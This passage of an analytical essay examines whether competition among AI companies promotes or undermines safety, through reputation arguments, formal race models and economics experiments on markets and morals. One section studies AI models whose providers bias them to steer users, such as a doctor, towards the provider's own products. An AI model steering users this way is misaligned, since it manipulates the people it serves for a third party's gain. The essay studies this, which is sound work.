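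The reputation argument holds only if firms earn a margin and buyers are informed enough not to simply choose the lowest price, so it does not favour the fiercest possible price competition. This fits Thanassoulis's result for mass markets.

The argument also depends on buyers finding out when a firm cheats. They will notice a noisy motor themselves, but an inspector or a journalist has to uncover qualities they can't observe. In the example at 104, cheating saves 10 a unit every year and risks a reputation worth 40, so honesty pays only if a firm that cheats has at least a one-in-four chance of being caught each year.

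Customers seem able to judge AI companies on some things but not others. Monthly subscribers soon notice useless or offensive answers and can leave, but they can't observe how carefully the company tested whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Large business customers can do some testing of their own, and outside evaluators can do more. Such testing is the best reply to the worry that companies only need to appear responsible, and it works well for faults that show up in small ways before they do great damage.

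Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows which period will be a firm's last, no premium is high enough to keep it honest in that period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers then won't pay for quality in that period, so the firm has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The premium can still work if the final date is uncertain. An AI company that expected its next model to decide the whole competition would be in much the same position as a firm in its last period, since losing future customers would matter little compared with winning.

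### Competition among misaligned AI providers

An AI provider can steer its users towards what suits the provider without breaking any promise. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well when every provider wants to steer them this way. Their example is a doctor who consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

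Suppose two companies sell rival drugs, A and B, and each drug is the better treatment for half of the patients. The figures below are illustrative. Each company values the outcome as the doctor does, then adds 0.3 if she prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.3 if she prescribes the rival's.

| Patient and prescription | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, she prescribes A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
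| A is better, she prescribes B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B is better, she prescribes A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B is better, she prescribes B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Neither company shares the doctor's goals, but in every row the average of the two companies' values equals hers. The biases cancel. This is the convex-hull condition. The convex hull of a set of goals is everything that we can make by taking weighted averages of them, with no negative weights. The condition is that the user's goals lie in the hull of the providers' goals, or close to it. In symbols, for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

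|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's valuation and U₁ to Uₖ are the *k* providers' valuations. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In the table the weights are one half each, and ε is zero.

Now suppose that both models always recommend A. The doctor averages 0.5 and the maker of B averages 0.2. If the maker of B switches to a model that recommends the better drug for each patient, the doctor will choose that model, and both she and the maker of B will average 0.6. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its model alone.

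The general proof works the same way. Any provider could offer the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and the user would pick it if she was doing worse without it. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch. The user can't gain much either, because a weighted average of the providers' valuations is within ε of her own both before and after the switch. Nobody needs to know the weights for this to hold. Collina and colleagues conclude that in every equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. If she tries the models and then settles on the best one, this holds without further assumptions about information. If she consults them all, it holds when an aligned model could have taught her the best action. A third version, with extra error terms, covers a user who chooses imperfectly.

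The result depends on the providers being biased in different directions. If each drug company gains from its own drug but doesn't mind the rival's, the average leans towards prescribing a drug, even for patients who need none. Adding more such companies would not remove that bias. AI companies may well share some interests that conflict with their users' interests, such as wanting them to spend more time with the product. The theorem also leaves out the cost of good behaviour. A provider can switch to the helpful model for free, whereas the clean firm pays 10 more a unit, so it does not answer the race argument where safety is expensive.

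The experiments test whether the condition is plausible. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those ratings as the user's values. They then created 100 slightly different AI raters by rewording the instructions for each. The best weighted average of these raters had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single rater. For films, they compared the AI ratings with real people's average ratings, and the reduction was about 71 per cent. The choice of weights matters, because a plain average did worse on the films than the best single rater. In survey data on political and social questions, mixtures of nine language models' answers also matched individual people better than any one model did.

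This is decent evidence that many models' errors can offset each other, but weaker evidence about companies, because most of the simulated raters were variants of one model with no commercial interests. The tests also measured average error, while the general guarantee limits the worst error. In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second provider often helped her a lot.

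*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to providers that serve many people with different goals, as real ones do. The extension requires that each company can tailor its model to each user and that a similar condition links users' goals to providers'. If a company must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. The company may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them from acting in ways it dislikes, and the paper gives an example of an equilibrium in which the models give users no useful information. A stricter condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee. Personalisation, which people often fear as a tool of manipulation, protects users here because providers have to compete for each of them separately.

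### People who do not buy

All these guarantees protect only the user. If she wants to forge documents, competition will lead firms to sell her an assistant that is good at forgery. People who bear an externality can't influence the firm by withholding purchases, because they aren't its customers.

Suppose a practice does 30 of harm to outsiders for each unit made with it, and avoiding it costs 10 per unit. It is then worth avoiding for every unit. But if only a fifth of buyers will pay the extra cost, firms avoid it for only a fifth of the units. For every 100 units sold, outsiders suffer 2,400 of harm that firms could have prevented for 800. The other buyers may not be especially callous. If the harm is spread evenly over a town of 1,000 people, a resident who pays 10 more for a unit made without the practice saves herself only 0.03. She might refuse to pay that and still vote for a law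 that made everyone pay.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) makes this point about language models that companies tune to win customers or votes. The public usually bears the cost of deceptive claims and disinformation, unless a court holds the company liable. Hanson accepts the problem and proposes extending liability law, perhaps with compulsory insurance, where AI failures would hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. In the example, the practice becomes unprofitable once a firm expects to pay for the harm more than one time in three, because its cost of 90 plus a third of the 30 in harm reaches 100. Liability is a good remedy for harms that a court can trace and a firm or its insurer can afford. It would do little about a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay, or nobody to sue. Relying on it also means accepting that customers alone won't protect outsiders, and Barnett's version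 of the argument also relies on both regulation and markets.

### Whose wants, and which ones

A market can also give people what they want and still produce results they dislike on reflection. Barnett makes this point himself, and he does not offer his prediction about AI values as reassurance. He expects people to use well-aligned AI mostly to increase their own consumption. He cites American spending data for 2019, in which the median household gave 3.1 per cent to gifts and charity, and notes that most people eat meat although many privately admit that they dislike causing animals to suffer. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, he thinks buyers might accept that too.

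One reply is that people pay for help with their better intentions. Someone might buy an AI assistant that pushes them to exercise, much as people now join a gym in January. Such purchases serve people's goals for their own lives but do less for animals. Another reply is that selfish wants become easier to satisfy as people grow richer, which leaves more to spend on moral aims. This is close to Shleifer's hope for the long run, but Barnett is unsure that wealth has made people give a larger share of their income. Overriding what buyers want also requires someone to decide which wants to overrule, and a developer or an official may judge no better than the buyers.

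Finally, customers' influence on firms depends on how much they spend. If one company buys 900 units and a hundred households buy one each, and only the households will pay for clean production, firms clean up a tenth of the output. A poor buyer who cares as much as a rich one may be able to pay only 3 extra for a clean product, while the rich buyer can pay 12. Defenders of the customer argument can fairly answer that cheap goods help the poor most, and that elections give each citizen one vote regardless of income.

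AI could make this imbalance worse. Hanson divides the future economy into AI systems, people who own those systems or the things they need, and everyone else. Almost all of us are in the last group today, and he expects its share of wealth to shrink as AI becomes more capable. If the change came suddenly, most people could lose the ability to earn a living. He suggests that people buy insurance now that would pay out if AI took most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets. That might keep them fed, but they would still buy a smaller share of what AI companies sell.

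## Formal models of competing AI companies

Formal models of AI developers usually include a large prize for finishing first, which Dewatripont and Tirole leave out. A firm that finishes late cannot recover by cutting its price, so their result that the number of rivals makes no difference does not apply.

### Teams that skimp on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of competition between AI teams. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because safety precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

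A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

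s = µ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk, because each wins only one time in five and so its own carelessness hurts it less often. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

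More surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk if the teams know nothing, a 33 per cent risk if each knows its own capability, and a 42 per cent risk if everyone knows everyone's. When all capabilities are known, a team just behind the leader could overtake it by skimping on safety, so the leader skimps to stay ahead. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses s = 0.1. A leader ahead by 1 or more chooses full safety, but it would have done so without knowing any capabilities, so the knowledge adds risk in close races without reducing it in others.

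Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams add risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent if µ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent if µ is 5. The risk falls when µ is 5 because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

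The effect of extra rivals also depends on which developer's safety level determines the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's does. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every developer ends up with a product and that the least restrained one determines the risk for all. If N developers are equally strong, one that makes its product 1 per cent stronger raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, where α measures how decisive an advantage is. With α at 1, the gain is about 0.25 percentage points against one rival and 0.09 against nine. The extra risk of catastrophe from loosening restrictions does not shrink nearly as much, so each developer has less reason to loosen them when there are more rivals. Competition between two developers is therefore the worst case, at least if a developer's gain from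 winning is smaller than its loss from a catastrophe.

This is little comfort, because one developer would be safer than two, and the most reckless developer sets the level of safety for everyone. If α is high enough, all developers drop their restrictions completely, no matter how little they value winning.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the more familiar conclusion that more competitors increase the risk. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

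Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race for it anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more.

The following example is illustrative and not theirs, but it produces all of these results. A firm puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it reaches AGI first, the chance of catastrophe is also s. The prize is worth $100 billion to the winner if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever caused it. A firm with resources r reaches AGI at a rate of rs a year, and firms discount the future at a rate ρ of 10 per cent a year. If its rivals put shares t into speed, the firm chooses s to maximise

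[rs(1 − 2s) − rΣt²] / [ρ + r(s + Σt)]

The first term on top is the firm's chance of winning in a given year times its average gain from winning, counting the prize as 1. The second is what it loses when a careless rival wins, and the bottom line adjusts for the wait. If there are n identical firms, the share they settle on solves

(3n − 1)(r/ρ)s² + [4 − (n − 1)(r/ρ)]s = 1

The figures in the table are for an industry that would reach AGI in ten months on average if it spent all its resources on speed. The last column shows how the risk changes if every firm's resources double.

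| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm when it arrives | Chance of catastrophe with doubled resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 6.1 years | +$73 billion | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 3.8 years | +$17 billion | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 3.3 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 3.0 years | −$16 billion | 28.7% |

Spending on safety only delays a firm that has no rivals, but if the firm has rivals, one of them may win the prize first. The more rivals it has, the more likely this is.

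With six firms, each has a 12 per cent chance of winning the prize safely and a 28 per cent chance of suffering a catastrophe, so each would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But if one firm withdraws and the others carry on as before, it gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the 28 per cent risk, so its average loss rises from $16 billion to $28 billion. This is the replacement logic again, except that the firm that refuses also suffers the harm. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda gives the same explanation of why firms would race for a prize of negative value. This logic could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AGI while spending billions on it, although they may simply expect to be more careful than their rivals.

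Extra resources can make firms more or less careful, depending on how many firms there are. A firm may spend on speed to beat its rivals or because it wants the benefits of AGI sooner. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having, and impatience pushes them to hurry. If their resources double, AGI will come soon anyway, so they have less reason to hurry and can take more care. When there are many firms, each expects to lose from AGI and holds back a little to postpone it. If their resources double, AGI will come soon whatever one firm does, so holding back achieves less and firms spend a larger share on speed. The changes in the table are small except for the single firm, but they imply that a government restricting computing power would make firms more careful if there are many and less careful if there are few.

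The critical number depends on how much a firm would lose in a catastrophe. In this example it is 2 + 1/d, where d is the cost of a catastrophe to one firm divided by the value of the prize. The critical number is three if d is 1 and twelve if d is 0.1. These calculations count only the firms' own gains and losses. Two firms would each expect to gain $17 billion from AGI while exposing the rest of the world to a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a race that is worthwhile for the firms may still be very bad for the public.

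Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A government project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. But fewer firms would leave customers with less choice, which weakens the customer argument.

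### When one firm's restraint makes others slow down

UChicago Harris reports that if one company in this kind of race can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off.

In the example with two firms, each spends 21.9 per cent of its resources on speed. If one commits to spending only 19 per cent, its rival does best to cut its own share to 21.2 per cent. The rival is now less likely to lose the race while it takes precautions, and it has less to fear from losing because the other firm's AGI would be safer. The overall chance of catastrophe falls from 21.9 to 20.2 per cent. After discounting for the wait, the firm that made the commitment expects to gain $12.8 billion instead of $12.4 billion, and its rival expects to gain $15.1 billion.

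Such commitments may be rare because, in these figures, the rival gains more than the firm that commits first. Each firm would therefore rather the other went first. As with the egg farmers, a promise alone would not work, because the first firm would gain by breaking it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem over time. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

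In one model, two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm, and it ends once both have stopped. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, competition does not push either past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still. For example, if further development would raise a firm's profits by 30 per cent a year while its rival stands still, the firm wants to continue until the risk of disaster reaches an alarming 30 per cent a year.

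Even this limit can fail if a firm is slow to detect that its rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses profits to it and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough and a further technical condition holds, both firms always stop eventually, and on average they overshoot the earlier limit by an amount comparable to the detection delay.

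The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In a simpler version of the model, if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster even if both were willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also makes each firm more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

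This result is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information adds risk, because the two models concern different information. A firm that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but one that learns its rival has stopped can stop too. If both models are right, outsiders should check whether companies have halted development, but should not publish how capable their unreleased models are. It may be hard to verify a halt without revealing those capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops cannot restart, which makes stopping a credible signal in their model. A company that announces a pause of a few weeks sends a weaker signal.

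### Everyday accidents in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition by studying different firms and harms. In the paper's formal model, one provider offers a language model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. In the main version of the formal model, the provider loses nothing directly.

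The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each client over a fee. Each client can pay for more safety training of its own before deciding how much to produce. A client's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of useful safety data behind a company's version of the model. The avoidable cost of accidents is b when n is 1, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as n rises. When β is 1, doubling the data halves this cost. The remaining cost, a, covers production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

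If A is the profit a client loses for each dollar added to its unit cost, and λ is the price of a batch of data, the client wants a total of

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Suppose, again for illustration, that β is 1, each batch of data costs $10,000, and a client's lost profit from avoidable accidents is $1 million divided by the number of batches. With five batches, the client loses $200,000 to accidents and spends $50,000 on data, for a total of $250,000. With twenty, it loses $50,000 and spends $200,000, for the same total. The cheapest choice is ten batches, at a total of $200,000.

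Two competing clients would not choose ten if they could agree on what was best for their joint profits. When one agency has fewer accidents its costs fall and it expands, partly at the other's expense. With m clients, the share of its gain that is not a rival's loss is

(2 − γ) / (2 + γ(m − 2))

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With two clients and γ at 0.8, the share is 60 per cent. For the industry as a whole, then, avoidable accidents cost only $600,000 divided by the number of batches, and the best choice is about 7.7 batches each. The clients buy ten because each is trying to take business from the other, and in this case the rivalry makes the chatbots safer.

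However, more clients do not necessarily mean more safety. With four clients instead of two and everything else the same, each is smaller and earns less from a safer chatbot, so each wants only about 8.5 batches. That is still far more than the 4.9 that would maximise industry profit. Tsoy's claim that competition raises safety investment mainly compares what firms choose separately with what they would choose together, so it can hold even if investment falls as more firms enter the market.

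Tsoy also compares investment with the amount that would maximize welfare, measured as consumers' gains from buying the goods plus the industry's profits. That amount is about 10.7 batches per client with two clients and 8.1 with four, so two clients buy slightly too little and four buy slightly too much. But the measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which would be a reason for more safety in both cases.

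### Why the provider may do too little

The provider benefits from safety only because clients will pay higher fees for a model that causes fewer accidents. Safety training by the provider helps every client at once, so it's often the cheapest way to make the model safer. But the provider has to bargain with clients over the gains and keeps only part of them.

Suppose the provider pays $2,500 for each batch of data, and its data is less suited to the travel business than the agencies' own. Four of its batches do as much for each agency as two of the agency's own, and sixteen do as much as four of the agency's own. Going from four to sixteen costs the provider $30,000 and saves each of the two agencies $20,000, so the three firms together would gain $10,000. But if the provider has equal bargaining power and charges a fixed subscription, it receives only half of the $40,000 the agencies save.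 It would lose $10,000 by doing the extra training, so it stops at four batches.

In this example the agencies make up the difference. They each want a total of ten batches, so they buy eight instead of six, which is wasteful but no less safe. But if the provider's training is cheap enough, or its clients numerous enough, the clients add no training of their own. Nobody then makes up the difference, and the model can end up less safe than the industry would like. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage charges lead clients to produce less.

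A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in this model, though a strict one might drive the provider out of the market or lead clients not to use AI. Larger fines for accidents increase investment by raising b. Both conclusions assume that regulators can measure safety properly and enforce the rules perfectly.

### Why the models disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the race models are about frontier developers, while the competitors in Tsoy's model are firms that use AI, such as travel agencies. The main version of Tsoy's model has only one AI provider, so it applies more to those firms than to frontier developers.

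Tsoy also considers different harms from the race models. Tsoy deals with accidents that are frequent enough to reduce with more data and that hurt the firm whose chatbot caused them, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. In the race models, a catastrophe harms everyone, including firms that were careful. Tsoy also assumes that access to AI does not let one client drive the others out of business, which rules out a large first-mover prize. Extra safety data never makes the AI less useful to Tsoy's clients, who pay only for the data. In the race models, money spent on safety can't be spent on speed, which is a form of alignment tax.

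Changing two assumptions in the earlier race example, one at a time, shows how much each matters. The first row below repeats the original results. In the second, a catastrophe harms only the firm that caused it. In the third, a catastrophe harms everyone, but all the firms share the prize equally, whoever reaches AGI first.

| | Chance of catastrophe with two firms | Chance of catastrophe with six firms |
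|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the prize, all suffer a catastrophe | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Winner takes the prize, only the firm at fault suffers | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| Firms share the prize, all suffer a catastrophe | 10.3% | 5.4% |

If only the firm at fault suffers from a catastrophe, no firm races for a prize of negative value, because it can always avoid the loss by being careful. Extra rivals still make the race more dangerous, though. When the firms share the prize, extra rivals make the race safer, because each firm gets a smaller part of the benefit but still bears the full harm of a catastrophe. In this example, the first-mover prize makes competition dangerous, and the shared catastrophe makes the race worse once it has started.

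*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts more weight on the shared catastrophe, which it says "cancels out" of the rivals' calculations in the race to AGI because each side suffers it whoever is responsible. That is too strong if a developer can make its own system safer. In the example, a firm that wins carelessly is more likely to suffer a catastrophe than one that wins carefully, which is why even six rivals spend most of their resources on safety. The paper also assumes that the first to reach AGI will gain decisive military, political and economic dominance over the second. If so, the prize is enormous and the first row applies. The third row may be closer to the truth if followers can catch up within months and customers divide their spending among several companies.

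AI companies sell everyday products while they develop more capable systems, so the incentives from both activities can affect the same company. The profits from a reliable chatbot can pay for research on AGI. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if all the companies grow richer in this way, AGI becomes safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many.

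## Controlled experiments on competition and moral choice

Most of the formal models take an owner's scruples as given and derive how she acts under competition. Experimenters can test whether trading or competing in itself makes people behave worse, which these models leave out.

### Ten euros or a mouse

The best-known experiment is *Morals and Markets*, which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in *Science* in 2013. Some participants decided alone whether to let a mouse die for money. According to the instructions quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), they were paid 20 euros for taking part and could earn 10 more if they let the mouse die, which was young and healthy and might have lived about two years. They had just watched a video of how it would be killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, as the University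 of Bonn explained in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). The experimenters bought and cared for each mouse that a participant saved.

Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less. In a second version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split 20 euros. The mouse died if they reached a deal; otherwise it lived and neither earned anything extra. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72 per cent) were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. A third version had nine sellers and seven buyers. The share willing to trade rose to 76 per cent, and the average price fell to 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

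Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that this happens because traders share the guilt, see others breaking the same norm, and think about profit instead of the mouse. The market setting made little difference when people traded goods with no moral significance, so a taste for bargaining probably doesn't explain the result on its own.

In the larger market, people could also reason that if they refused to trade, someone else would take their place. This was partly true for sellers. There were two more sellers than buyers, so a buyer who refused did prevent a trade, but a seller who refused didn't save a mouse as long as the other sellers could serve every willing buyer.

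But the share of people willing to let a mouse die had already risen from 46 to 72 per cent when one seller dealt with one buyer and neither had a competitor. Adding competitors raised it by only 4 more percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Competition mainly lowered the price, so sellers let a mouse die for less money. That fits the race argument's claim that competition erodes profits, but it is weak evidence that competition makes more people willing to do harm.

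The economists Breyer and Weimann (2015), in *Of morals, markets and mice*, rejected the conclusion for "at least four reasons" and thought the results pointed, if anything, the opposite way. In their view, the pairs were essentially bargaining over how to divide some money, and calling the players "buyer" and "seller" only made this look like a market. One could also argue that a supermarket shopper, who faces a fixed price and decides alone whether to take the cheaper, crueller product, is more like the person choosing between 10 euros and a mouse than like two people haggling. The people choosing alone saved more mice, so this comparison would reverse the conclusion.

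Falk and Szech (2015) replied that this opposite reading is unwarranted. The dispute is partly about the word "market", for which economists have no standard definition. Both settings also occur in business, since a firm that posts prices in its shop may haggle with its suppliers.

### One round or ten

The comparison was also uneven in a simpler way, because people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained over ten rounds. Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller asked for or accepted in any round, so a seller who held out for nine rounds and gave in once counted as willing.

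In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from that of the extra rounds. They recruited 666 students in Zurich and replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India. The experimenters would donate 60 Swiss francs, the average cost of an operation, unless participants chose to take up to 20 francs for themselves. To check that people saw this as a moral question, they asked 62 of the students how most people would judge someone who took the 20 francs, and all but one expected disapproval.

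The main experiment had a two-by-two design. In the market version, two people had three minutes to agree on a split of 20 francs, and if they agreed, the patient got no donation. In the other version, one person decided which splits to accept, and her partner had no say. In each version, some groups did this once and others did it ten times, knowing that a random draw would pick the one round that counted. The table shows the share of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

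| | One round | Ten rounds, judged by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, judged by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

With the number of rounds held constant, the market made almost no difference. Repetition accounted for nearly all of the increase from 41.2 per cent for a single decision made alone to 74.5 per cent for ten rounds of trading. Comparing only those two figures does, in a sense, reproduce Falk and Szech's result, but the two conditions differ in the number of rounds as well as in the presence of a market.

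Some of this comes from judging people by their most selfish decision. About 40 per cent of those who decided alone ten times gave the same answer every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided only once. Among the rest, whose answers varied, nine in ten accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42 per cent did so in their most scrupulous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that people used a generous choice in one round to justify a selfish one in another.

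Repetition still had some effect on each person's median price, which a single lapse can't change much. By that measure, about 57 per cent were willing to take the money over ten rounds, against 41 or 42 per cent in a single round. But people did not become steadily more selfish as the rounds went on, so repetition doesn't seem to have gradually hardened them.

Measuring what traders will accept is also difficult because someone who would have settled for 8 francs may get 12 and so look more scrupulous than she is. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who would take any amount up to 20 francs. In one round, that was 62 per cent of those who decided alone and 56 per cent of the traders. Over ten rounds, judged by each person's lowest price, it was 79 and 85 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

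With about a hundred decision-makers in each group, the one-round comparison rules out a market effect as large as the 26 points in the mouse experiment, but not one of 10 points. Bartling and colleagues don't conclude that markets are harmless, and they cite other work on laboratory product markets with a fair option as evidence that markets may erode values.

The traders in this experiment also had no rivals, so it provides little evidence about competition. But if repeated temptation is what weakens standards, a monopoly is as vulnerable as any other firm, because its managers also face the same choice week after week.

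### Forty-five designs

Huber and colleagues tested the effect of competition directly in 45 experiments and found that it makes behaviour slightly worse on average. They received designs from 95 research teams and picked 50 at random, but only 45 were ready in time. Each experiment had a competitive version, a control version and about 400 online participants.

The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying helped them win. In another design, 25 people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, and each then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, groups of four competed for symbolic medals and could then raise or lower each other's pay.

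The puzzle design resembles the situation of a firm that cuts corners to beat a rival. In the slider design, the competition is already over when people choose how much to give, so giving less can't help them win. If they give less anyway, the reason must be something like the one Hirsch proposed, that taking part in markets changes what people value. In 26 of the 45 designs, how morally people behaved affected their chance of winning. If the race argument is right, competition should have a larger effect in those 26 than in the other 19, where behavior did not affect the chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, although they had limited statistical power to detect one.

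The average harm was 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.027 to 0.144. A standard deviation measures how much people differ. If charitable gifts out of 50 pence typically differed by 20 pence, an effect this size would lower the average gift by less than 2 pence. If you compared a random person from the competitive version with one from the control, the competitor would behave worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. In the mouse experiment, the increase from 46 to 72 per cent is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, about eight times as large.

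A small average effect can still matter at the extremes. If competition worsened everyone's moral behavior by 0.086 standard deviations, the number of people more than two standard deviations worse than the average without competition would rise by about a fifth. That increase could be important for harms that one reckless person can cause. But we can't tell from the experiments whether competition affects everyone equally.

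The result of a single design can miss the overall average for two reasons. A sample of 400 people is never perfectly typical, which adds an error of about 0.108 standard deviations. And the true effect differs between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169. Together these come to

√(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20

which is more than twice the average effect. If we picked one design at random, its result would have a 95 per cent chance of falling somewhere between a harm of 0.48 and an improvement of 0.31. Recruiting more people would not help much, because even with an unlimited number of participants the range would run from a harm of 0.42 to an improvement of 0.25. Using more designs does help. Averaging 45 of them cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.20/√45, or 0.03, and it would take about twenty before an effect of this size stood out clearly from zero.

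In the analysis that treated all the designs alike, seven of the 45 suggested at the 5 per cent significance level that competition harms moral behaviour, two suggested that it improves it, and 36 were unclear. A team that had run only one of those two designs might have concluded in good faith that competition improves moral behaviour.

Even 0.086 may be a little high. The teams rated one another's designs before the data came in, and among the better-rated half, the average effect was not distinguishable from zero. In four designs, people seemed to drop out of one version more often than the other, and without those four the estimate falls to 0.066. But the participants were strangers who met online and played for small sums, and a manager whose job is at stake might respond more strongly.

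### Volunteers in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment that was closer to the models of AI developers. They paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

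The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on her group.

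The 338 people in the analysed sample chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. They were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that they would be. A person's general taste for gambling also did not predict Unsafe choices, as the researchers had expected it to.

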